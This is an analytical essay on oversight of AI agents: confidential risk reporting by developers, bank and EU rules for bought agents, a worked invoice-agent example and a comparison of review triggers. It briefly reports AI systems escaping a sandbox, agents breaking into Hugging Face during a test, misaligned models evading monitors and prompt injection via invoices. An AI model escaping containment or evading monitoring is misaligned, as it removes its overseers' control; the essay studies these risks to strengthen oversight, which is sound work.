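Developers have real reasons not to publish all this. How a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, and news of a large new model in training is valuable to competitors. A public report that a company had shifted most of its computing to internal use could also lead rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues accept these concerns and suggest that the public could get rounded or normalised figures, sometimes after a delay, while regulators and outside assessors get the details under confidentiality agreements.

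Protecting trade secrets is therefore a strong argument against full publication but a weak one against confidential reporting. The state laws already keep the risk summaries from the public. They also let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish, if the developers give a reason for the redactions as far as secrecy permits and keep the full version for five years.

Describing a monitoring system in a report can help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it, but the risk depends on how detailed the description is. OpenAI published the four layers of its monitoring and the share of unflagged activity it samples, so it presumably judged that disclosing this was safe. The exact instructions given to a monitor, or a list of attacks it is known to miss, would be far more useful to an attacker.

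Secrecy can also leave a system weaker. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring found flaws that the company had missed. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to unpublished versions, that the testers found ways around the safeguards, and that the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards. Confidential access made this possible without requiring the details to be made public.

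Even confidential reports carry some risk, because an office that holds several developers' risk assessments is an attractive target for hackers. New York and California require their offices to restrict access to the reports. This risk is a good reason to send regulators no more secrets than they need, but they need enough evidence to check a developer's conclusions.

The burden of reporting is a lesser objection. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and developers already run many of these tests before a release. The proposal can't rule out embarrassment, since a developer that admits its agents run for days without supervision may face awkward questions even if only a regulator reads the report.

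### When a report on Mythos Preview was due

Anthropic published its reports on Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 42 days after staff got access to the model. By then, partners could use it too. SB 53 requires a transparency report no later than deployment to third parties, so a report on 7 April would normally meet that deadline.

California might not have learned anything sooner from the three-monthly summaries. If a developer files one every 91 days and starts using a new model at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a filing date falls within the next 42 days is 42/91, or about 46%. A model released 42 days after its first internal use would therefore be slightly more likely than not to become public before the next summary was due.

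Under the standard that Maheshwari and colleagues propose, Anthropic would have needed a risk report when it first used the model internally, about six weeks before it published one. That report would have been based on a single day of tests, so it would have been less reliable than the one in April. Officials could still have learned from it that a much more capable model was in use, what access it had and how little the company yet knew about the model.

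Anthropic also has a Risk Report dated February 2026, the month staff began using Mythos Preview. Whether the report should have covered that model depends on whether the company had promised in its policy to cover every model in internal use on the publication date or only those it had finished assessing. If such a promise is part of the company's published framework, California's SB 53 requires the company to keep it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

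## Review in firms that buy their AI agents

When a bank, hospital or manufacturer buys an agent, its review is mostly about its own decisions on which of its systems the agent can reach, which tasks the agent gets and which results people check. The buyer can't repeat most of the tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, because it can't see the training records or the model's internal activity. The state laws on internal use don't require the buyer to file anything.

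### Evidence from the supplier and from the firm

A supplier can report how its model behaved in tests, but not how the agent will handle the buyer's own records or how much harm a mistake there would do. For example, two hospitals may receive the same test results for an agent, though one lets it summarise meeting notes and the other lets it change appointments.

| Question | What the supplier can provide | What the firm must find out itself |
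| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model misbehave? | Test results, known faults, reports from outside testers | Results of a trial on its own tasks, using a copy of its systems |
| What can the agent reach? | A list of the permissions the product can use | The permissions it has granted, and whether the others are really blocked |
| How often is it wrong? | Average error rates on general tests | The error rate on its own work |
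| Has the product changed? | Notice of new models and functions | A comparison of old and new results on the same saved tasks |
| Can people stop it? | Instructions for suspending the agent | How long a stop takes, and whether staff can continue without the agent |

Firms can use contracts to obtain some of the supplier's evidence. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests clauses on approved uses, the use of customer data for training, other AI companies the supplier relies on, material changes, incident reports, audit rights and liability. The clause on changes matters most for the timing of a review. Suppliers can add AI functions to software that a firm already uses, or replace the underlying model, and the existing contract may not require them to disclose it. The firm could then be using an agent without having decided to.

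A set of saved tasks helps the firm check a new version, though rare faults will seldom show up in so short a test.

### How banks review their models

Banks have long had to review software whose workings they could only partly see. In April 2011, US bank supervisors issued SR 11-7, their guidance on statistical and financial models, such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. It covers *model risk*, the danger of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The supervisors asked banks to review each model at least once a year to see whether it still worked as intended and whether the existing *validation*, the check of its performance and limits, was still enough.

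Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks spent heavily on regular model validation and documentation. Industry feedback and comments from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank supervisor, indicated that the model risk guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an earlier clarification that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

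Three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, sets no fixed interval for review. The amount of review depends on a model's *materiality*, which is made up of its exposure and its purpose. *Exposure* is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Models whose *purpose* is to help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.

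Exposure roughly tracks how extensively a bank uses a model. Suppose a bank applies a bought credit model to $20 million of loans and judges it immaterial. The bank may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. If the bank extends the model to $2 billion of loans, exposure rises a hundredfold, even though the software and the date of first use haven't changed. A model's purpose can make it highly material even if it runs only four times a year, for example when the bank uses it to calculate how much capital the law requires.

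Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may start earlier, but should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Afterwards, the timing of further validation depends on such things as the model's purpose and how often and how much it changes. Two other events call for another look:

- The bank wants to use the model for something beyond its original application. It should then consider analysing the new use and reviewing the existing controls.
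- Performance departs meaningfully from what the bank expected. It may then need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. A department head who chose the agent and has promised savings from it would not be independent enough.

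The agencies accept that the supplier of a bought model may withhold code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank or an outside party to validate the model and compare its results with actual outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document and evaluate the changes.

This is a good precedent for scaling a review to use, but it has limits. The Federal Reserve defines model risk by financial consequences, so a hospital would have to measure exposure in other terms, such as the number of patients whose treatment depends on the output. The guidance also lets each bank decide what counts as material. A bank that sets a high threshold will have less to validate, much as an AI developer can define "extensively" to suit itself.

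### Why the bank guidance leaves out agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A footnote leaves their controls to each bank's ordinary risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about agents for themselves.

Although the exclusion has some justification, it left the systems that most needed guidance with the least. A credit model gives an estimate, which a bank can compare with later repayments, while an agent takes actions that may have no single correct answer. Checking an agent once may also not be enough. As Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains, an agent can respond differently to the same request, and its behaviour can shift when someone changes the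 prompts or the supplier changes the model. But these are reasons to review agents more often.

On 4 November, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because the US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the framework covers agents of quite modest ability.

Examiners may classify an agent by the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Its technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. The rules-based agent would probably fall outside SR 26-2 even without the exclusion of agents, because the definition of a model leaves out software that only follows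 fixed rules.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the four illustrative risk tiers. The lowest contains internal tools that take no direct action and have no access to customer or financial data. The next covers decision-support tools whose output a person must approve and whose results the firm can reverse. The high-risk tier includes messages to customers that agents initiate, and the critical tier includes autonomous payment agents. Help with writing code appears in both the lowest tier and the high-risk one, depending on whether it changes internal code or access to data, so a firm that classified its agents by product name would miss the difference.

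The OCC distinguishes a *human in the loop*, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a *human on the loop*, who watches the agent and can step in. Either role can become a formality, and the framework warns against reducing it to "a nominal click". Examiners may treat an action outside the agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

The framework isn't binding, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The laws on payments, lending and consumer protection still apply whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. A "matter requiring attention" is a formal finding that a bank must address. Under rules in force since 2 November, an OCC examiner can issue one only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk, so a missing inventory would not normally be enough.

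Most US banks answer first to state agencies, which oversee about 79% of them, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

### Rules and standards for other buyers

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on firms that use *high-risk* AI systems. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, such as screening job applicants, judging whether a person can repay a loan, or acting as a safety component in certain medical devices or machines.

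A firm that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Public bodies and some private firms, including those that assess people's credit, must examine the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

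EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An agent that handles supplier invoices would probably not be high-risk under the EU AI Act, however much money it moved. But a firm can take on heavier duties by changing what an agent does. If it uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the Act can treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system, with most of the duties of a company that built one.

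Firms can also use two voluntary standards. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems, defining how people will oversee them, managing the risks of third-party products and being able to switch a system off. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, describes a management system for organisations that build or use AI. It requires them to repeat their risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. An outside auditor can certify that a firm's management of AI meets the standard, but this does not certify that a particular agent is safe.

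| Text | Who it is for | Does it cover a bought invoice agent? | Is it binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | No | No |
| OCC framework | Examiners of national banks and federal savings associations | Yes, at those banks | No |
| EU AI Act, duties of users | Firms that use high-risk systems | Probably not | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
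| NIST framework | Any organisation | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that builds, supplies or uses AI | Yes | Only if a contract requires it |

Most firms that buy an ordinary office agent decide for themselves how to review it, subject to general laws on accounts, privacy and payments.

### Whether firms know what they have

A firm can review its agents only if it knows which ones it uses. The Federal Reserve describes model inventories as common practice among banks. But a bank's inventory could be complete under the Fed's SR 26-2 guidance and include no agents, because the guidance doesn't cover them.

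By June 2026, US examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in riskier areas such as lending and sanctions checks, and to show whether they had "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October the questions also covered agents' limits, audit trails and approvals. In the same report, a cybersecurity partner at the accountancy firm Grant Thornton says that adoption often outpaces controls, but he gives no figures, and his firm advises clients on such matters. The examiners' questions do not show how many banks can answer them.

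Even an AI developer can lose track of who has what access, as Anthropic did when its internal exemption from safety filters extended to outside contractors. An inventory of the people covered by each exemption might have exposed the mistake sooner, if someone had compared it with the actual settings.

### One invoice agent, three approvals

A manufacturer that receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month might buy an agent to help with them and give it more authority in three steps.

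| Task | New access | Possible loss | Check | Who approves the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft replies to suppliers | Read the invoice inbox, purchase orders and supplier records | The firm accepts a disputed bill or reveals one supplier's prices to another | A clerk reads and sends every reply | Head of accounts payable |
| Post entries | Write to the accounts | Duplicate bills, wrong tax, false accounts | Software matches each entry to an order and a delivery; clerks check mismatches and a random sample | Financial controller |
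| Release payments up to a limit | Send money from one bank account | Money that the firm can't recover | Fixed limits, verified bank details, live monitoring; a person releases larger payments | Finance director, after an independent review |

As long as the agent only drafts replies, the clerk is the main protection. An invoice might contain hidden instructions to disclose other suppliers' prices, an attack called *prompt injection*, but nothing leaves the firm until the clerk sends it. The firm can test whether this protection works. Reviewing 2,000 replies a month at three minutes each takes 100 hours. If the records show that clerks approved them all in five hours, they spent an average of nine seconds on each. The firm could also add a few faulty drafts to the queue and count how many the clerks reject.

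Before the agent posts anything, it can propose entries for six weeks while clerks keep posting their own, which would give about 3,000 comparisons. If none showed a serious error, the firm could probably expect fewer than two serious errors a month. The agent should not also get permission to change purchase orders or delivery records, because it could then alter them to match a false invoice.

Good results in posting are weaker evidence about payments. Once the agent can send money, fraudsters have a reason to study it, and they will look for the rare invoice that fools it. The consequences are also harder to undo, which is an argument for human approval of every payment. A firm that prefers speed and can afford small losses may still let the agent pay minor bills, but it should first work out the most it could lose:

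greatest loss = largest total the agent can pay in a day × days until someone notices.

If the limit is $1,000 per payment, the bank allows 100 payments a day and nobody notices a problem for three days, the firm could lose $300,000. A fraudster can get around the limit on single payments by splitting a $5,000 bill into five. A daily cap of $20,000 would reduce the greatest possible loss to $60,000. The firm may have to bear that loss itself, since the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT found significant gaps in how standard insurance policies cover generative AI, in a report cited by American Banker.

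If the firm later raises the limit to $5,000 and has no daily cap, the largest possible loss rises from $300,000 to $1.5 million. The agent's supplier, task and account access stay the same, so an inventory that records only "can release payments" would not show the change. The inventory should include the limit, and the finance director should approve each increase as a new step.

Someone must also be able to revoke the agent's access to the bank account at once, including at weekends if it pays bills then. The clerks need enough practice to process invoices by hand if the agent is stopped. If they have all moved to other jobs, the firm may hesitate to stop the agent even when it suspects something is wrong.

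## Choosing what makes a review due: start date, capability or depth of use

The manufacturer had to approve its invoice agent three times after a single purchase, because the agent could do more harm with each new task. AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. They could require a safety review when use begins, when a model reaches a certain capability, when an agent gains new access, when the firm starts using the agent more deeply, or at fixed intervals.

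### The argument for depth

The argument for going by depth of use has three premises:

1. An agent can do more harm if it has more access, takes more actions and does more work that nobody checks.
2. Access, volume and unchecked work all tend to increase after first use.
3. They increase at different rates, so firms that start on the same day come to need different amounts of oversight.

It follows that the start date is a poor guide to how much oversight an agent needs.

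The first premise follows from the earlier formula for unnoticed failures once cost is added. Let *n* be an agent's daily actions, *u* the unchecked share, *r* the chance that an action is harmful, and *c* the average cost of a harmful action. If checks always work, then

expected harm per day = *n* × *u* × *r* × *c*.

Deeper use raises *n* and *u*, and wider access raises *c*. The start date isn't in the formula, but it has some bearing on *r*, because a firm knows least about an agent's faults on the first day. That is a good reason to hold a review then, and the argument for basing reviews on depth of use doesn't weaken it.

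Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best evidence that how closely people check an AI agent changes after they first use it. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the increase may come from users who wanted this freedom from the start but had to change the setting first.

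Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is plausible, though Anthropic concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Oversight probably declines less than the approval figures alone suggest.

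Risk also doesn't always rise when people intervene less. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the formula, *u* may have risen while *r* fell, and these figures don't show which change was larger.

A supplier can also change how an AI system's actions are checked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace user approval as the default on several plans, including the team plan. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic says that in tests it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did, so the change may well make the work safer. But a team can now go from approving every action to approving very few without a new model or a new start date.

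Kwon and Casper argue that a gradual expansion of internal use may have "no single triggering moment". It is also unclear, if a company splits one assessed system into several variants, whether each variant has its own start date or inherits the original's.

Evidence from older technologies supports the third premise. Among Spanish savings banks and British machine-tool users, early adopters were not reliably the heaviest users. Agent use differs widely even between colleagues at OpenAI.

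The start date can still help a firm decide when to review an agent again, even if it is a poor guide to what the firm will find. If approval declines with experience, a firm can expect an agent to need another review after a few hundred sessions.

### Objections and replies

METR and Stix and colleagues want the main tests to come before a company depends on a model. Stix and colleagues ask developers to test for scheming and put safeguards in place before internal use, to base each employee's access on need, and to write a system card before internal deployment as well as before release. They ask for this because grave harm can occur before a company makes deep use of a model. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their argument, since the agents responsible were taking a test and did no practical work for OpenAI.

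A defender of depth can reply that access is part of depth, so those agents were already in deep use on their first day. But the review would then fall on the same day as a first-use review, so choosing depth as the trigger would make little practical difference. The reply also doesn't address theft, since a thief can copy the weights of a model that nobody uses. Depth is therefore inadequate as the only trigger, but one early review may not be enough either.

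A firm that waits for deep use before reviewing a system may also find that it can no longer stop using it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. The paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. By the time use is deep enough to require a review, the firm may have fewer people who can carry it out and more to lose from an unfavourable result.

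The best reply is to settle the consequences of a review before the firm depends on the agent. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding what an agent may do, has an organisation approve a whole "operating envelope": the permitted actions, accounts, data and tools, limits on use, how long the permission lasts, and what would end it. If permission expires unless renewed, people who want to keep using the agent have to make the case for it. An unfavourable review can also return the agent to its last approved level instead of switching it off, which makes the decision less disruptive and so more likely. This works only if staff can still handle the work that comes back to them.

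Depth is also hard to measure and easy to understate. Kwon and Casper describe a choice between two kinds of test. A regulator can ask what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it into sensitive infrastructure. Such tests are close to the actual risk but depend on companies' own reports. Or the regulator can set a mechanical limit, such as a cap on the total computation a company has used to run a model before review is due. This is easier to verify but may include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

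*Comprehension Audits* cites a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which one participant doubted that any precise limit would help. The participant objected that "the more concrete your red line", the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion.

Despite these difficulties, a rough measure is good enough to detect large changes. If an agent's use rises from 200 actions a day to 2,000, an error of 30% in either figure won't hide the increase. The choice of measure matters more than its precision. In Claude Code, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds over several months, while the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A firm that tracked only the median would have seen almost no change. Firms should also count human and automated checks separately. Otherwise, a switch to auto mode could make unchecked work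 appear to rise sharply or disappear, depending on whether the firm counts the automated check.

A firm can record what an AI system has access to more easily than how much it relies on the system. Chan and colleagues say that listing what AI systems may do without approval is among the most feasible measures for companies to start with.

Another objection is that the number of actions an agent takes doesn't measure how much damage its access allows. An agent that renames a million temporary files is much less dangerous than one that makes a single change to a training run. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes a related point about irreversible actions, such as payments, emails to outsiders and changes to live databases. If the remaining risk from these actions is unacceptable, reviewing them afterwards is not enough, and a person needs the chance to intervene before they take effect.

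A firm can meet this objection by giving more weight to unchecked actions with serious consequences. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take about 80 irreversible ones. At three minutes each, people could approve those in four hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. However, the 0.8% is an average that Claude itself estimated, and an agent that only sends emails would have a far higher rate.

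*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that an agent waiting for approval of one action continue with any steps that don't depend on that action's result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* regards approving every action as impossible in long and complex tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable.

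A model's capability may matter more than its start date or depth of use. According to *Comprehension Audits*, Dario Amodei has proposed capability checkpoints, and Lifland and colleagues want a compulsory delay before a model may help with AI research. A more capable model can do more with the same permissions. It may also get around them, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did when it got out of its sandbox, so a list of permissions can understate what it can reach. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that safety arguments based on what a model cannot do are the most likely to fail over time.

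The longest turns in Claude Code lengthened smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone explained the change. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also played a part. A firm that reviewed its agents only when a new model arrived would have missed some of this change. Capability is still needed as a trigger, though, because a new model can change the risk immediately while every measure of depth of use stays the same.

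### Five triggers compared

| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Main cost | How an outsider could verify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First use | Obvious faults and unsafe settings before staff rely on the agent | Rare faults and all later changes | A delay for each new agent | Compare the date of the review with the first entries in the access logs |
| Capability level | A stronger model, possibly while it is still in training | The same model with wider access or less checking | Expert testing of many versions | Repeat the tests, if the developer gives access to the model |
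| Calendar | Slow change and forgotten agents | Anything that happens between two dates | Reviews of agents that haven't changed | See whether the report arrived on time |
| Change of access | New permissions before they take effect | Growth in volume, less checking, and access that an agent gains by breaking out | Many small requests | Compare the list of permissions with the actual settings |
| Depth of use | More work, less checking and greater reliance | Grave harm from light use | Constant measurement, and reviews of agents that are hard to stop | Inspect a sample of logs, or check the total computation used |

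A calendar deadline is the easiest trigger to verify but the least connected to harm. An official can see that a report is late without knowing anything about AI, which helps explain why the American state laws rely on summaries every three months. Depth of use is more closely tied to risk, but an outsider can verify it only with access to the developer's logs. Total computation is a possible compromise, though a single dangerous command uses almost none and a long, harmless job may use a great deal. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect figures on computing power use and on AI's part in high-stakes decisions, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

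A sensitive review trigger can itself do harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that human oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work alone. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), people approve without thinking when an agent asks for approval too often, but if it asks too rarely, the request may come after an irreversible step. The paper considers the right balance an open research question.

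Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, because it expects them to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer such rules, but its data on how experienced users work support the point. The argument is weaker against review triggers, because a review examines the whole arrangement from time to time and may well conclude that people should approve fewer actions and watch more closely.

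### One agent over six months

Suppose a developer gives its staff a coding agent on 1 January and keeps the same model for six months. The figures are invented, and to keep the example simple, staff's use of the agent changes on only two dates.

| From | Actions a day | Share unchecked | Unchecked actions a day | Write access to the training pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January | 200 | 0% | 0 | No |
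| 1 March | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | No |
| 1 June | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | Yes |

The share of unchecked work rises even though staff check more actions. They check 200 a day in January, 1,600 in March and 4,000 in June. At one minute each, June's checks take about 67 hours a day, or more than eight full shifts.

| Trigger | Rule in this example | Reviews due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First use | Before staff get the agent | 1 January |
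| Capability level | Before staff get a more capable model than the last one reviewed | 1 January at most |
| Calendar | Every three months after the start | 1 April and 1 July |
| Change of access | Before the agent gets a new permission | 1 June |
| Depth of use | When unchecked actions first pass 100 a day, and whenever they have doubled since the last review | 1 March and 1 June |

With only a first-use review, the developer would examine the agent just once, while people were checking all 200 of its daily actions. A capability trigger would not prompt another review because the model stays the same. But if staff had received a stronger model on 1 May, with the same permissions and workload, only the capability trigger would have made a review due that day.

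Reviewers following the calendar would find the 1 March changes a month late, on 1 April. Their next review, on 1 July, would come after the agent had taken 180,000 unchecked actions in June with write access to the training pipeline. If one in 10,000 were harmful, that would be about 18 harmful actions.

A change-of-access review would happen in June, before the agent could alter the pipeline, but it would miss the tenfold rise in March, when the agent gained no new permission. The depth trigger would respond to both changes, but only after the agent had exceeded the level. The developer can avoid this delay by using the level as a limit, so that the agent can't take a 101st unchecked action in a day until someone approves more.

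### Small increases that add up

Use usually grows gradually, and small increases, like small model updates, can add up without any one of them making a review due. For example, if a firm reviews an agent only when a single change raises its daily actions by at least 25%, eight successive increases of 10% would more than double its use without a review (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

If the number of actions and the share left unchecked both rise by a tenth at each step, the number of unchecked actions rises by 21% each time. That is still below 25%, but after eight steps there are about 4.6 times as many unchecked actions as at the start. An agent that began with 2,000 actions a day, 400 of them unchecked, would end with about 4,290 a day, about 1,840 of them unchecked.

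Measuring the total change since the last review also closes this gap. The third increase would bring the total increase to 33% and make a review due, and the sixth would make another due.

The threshold also determines how many reviews a firm must carry out. If use grows smoothly by a factor of *G* and a review is due each time it has grown by a factor of *k*, then

number of reviews = ln *G* / ln *k*, rounded down.

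*G* is 50 when use grows from 200 to 10,000 actions a day. With a threshold of 25% (*k* = 1.25), the firm would need 17 reviews in five months, or one about every nine days. If it waited for use to double, it would need five. With a tenfold threshold it would need only one, at 2,000 actions a day, and the later rise to 10,000 would not trigger a review. Doubling seems a sensible threshold for an agent whose use grows this fast, especially if some of the reviews can be short.

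### A combined rule

Each trigger misses something that another catches, so a firm could combine them. It would review an agent:

- before first use, including the first test or training run that gives it tools;
- before it gets a more capable model, weaker safeguards or a new permission;
- before its total or unchecked actions exceed the limits set at the last review;
- after a serious incident that nobody foresaw;
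- no later than three months after the last review.

The combined rule need not add many reviews. At the coding agent's first review on 1 January, reviewers might allow 500 actions a day, all checked. Staff would need a second review before the expansion on 1 March. The calendar deadline, the new permission and the higher volume would all fall on 1 June, so one review could cover them. That makes three reviews in six months, though steadier growth would require more unless the reviewers set generous limits.

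*Risk Reporting* proposes something similar for reports to regulators. A developer would write a new safety argument if the model's means, motive or opportunity to do harm had increased since the last one, or after a significant unforeseen incident. It would have 14 days to send a full update, or a shorter update if the change had undermined only part of the argument. A single small change, such as a new tool, would not require an update, but quarterly reports would cover small changes that had added up.

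This schedule is reasonable for informing a regulator but too slow for a firm's own control. At June's rate, the coding agent would take 84,000 unchecked actions in 14 days. The scheme also applies only to systems riskier than any the developer has released. Its examples of what adds risk are greater capability, weaker safeguards and training methods that make misalignment harder to rule out. They don't include wider access, although the definition of internal use mentions it. A developer might therefore argue that an agent built on a public model was exempt, even after the agent gained the ability to change the training pipeline.

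Developers could adopt a combined rule without a new law. As Kwon and Casper note, California and New York already require large developers to describe what triggers an update to their frameworks and how they decide that a model has changed enough to require disclosure. A developer could write the five conditions into that description, and the state could then hold the developer to them.

Under the combined rule, a team could stay below a limit of 100 unchecked actions by running ten agents that each take 90, or 900 in total. The firm therefore has to count across all copies and variants that share a model or work on the same systems. *AI-GRACE* has organisations consider agents' simultaneous actions and total exposure for a similar reason, but this becomes difficult when agents start other agents.

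The rule also depends on what counts as a check. If a person approves 4,000 changes without understanding them, the log will still show 4,000 checked actions. *Comprehension Audits* proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help, much as a student defends a thesis. The team would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but would not have to explain why the model itself acts as it does. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that piece of work until it had fixed the problem. Sampling reduces the work involved, but a developer would still have to let auditors interrupt its research.

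More triggers also mean more review requests, and reviewers who approve most of them may stop reading closely. Short reviews for small changes would help, but someone must decide which changes are small, and that person may be under pressure to avoid delays.

Another weakness is that the firm chooses its own limits. A developer that expects to reach 10,000 actions a day by June could approve that number on 1 January, along with 6,000 unchecked actions and write access to the training pipeline. It would be following the rule, and its next review would not be due until 1 April unless it changed the model or had an incident. An outside auditor could object to such limits only if the developer had to disclose them.
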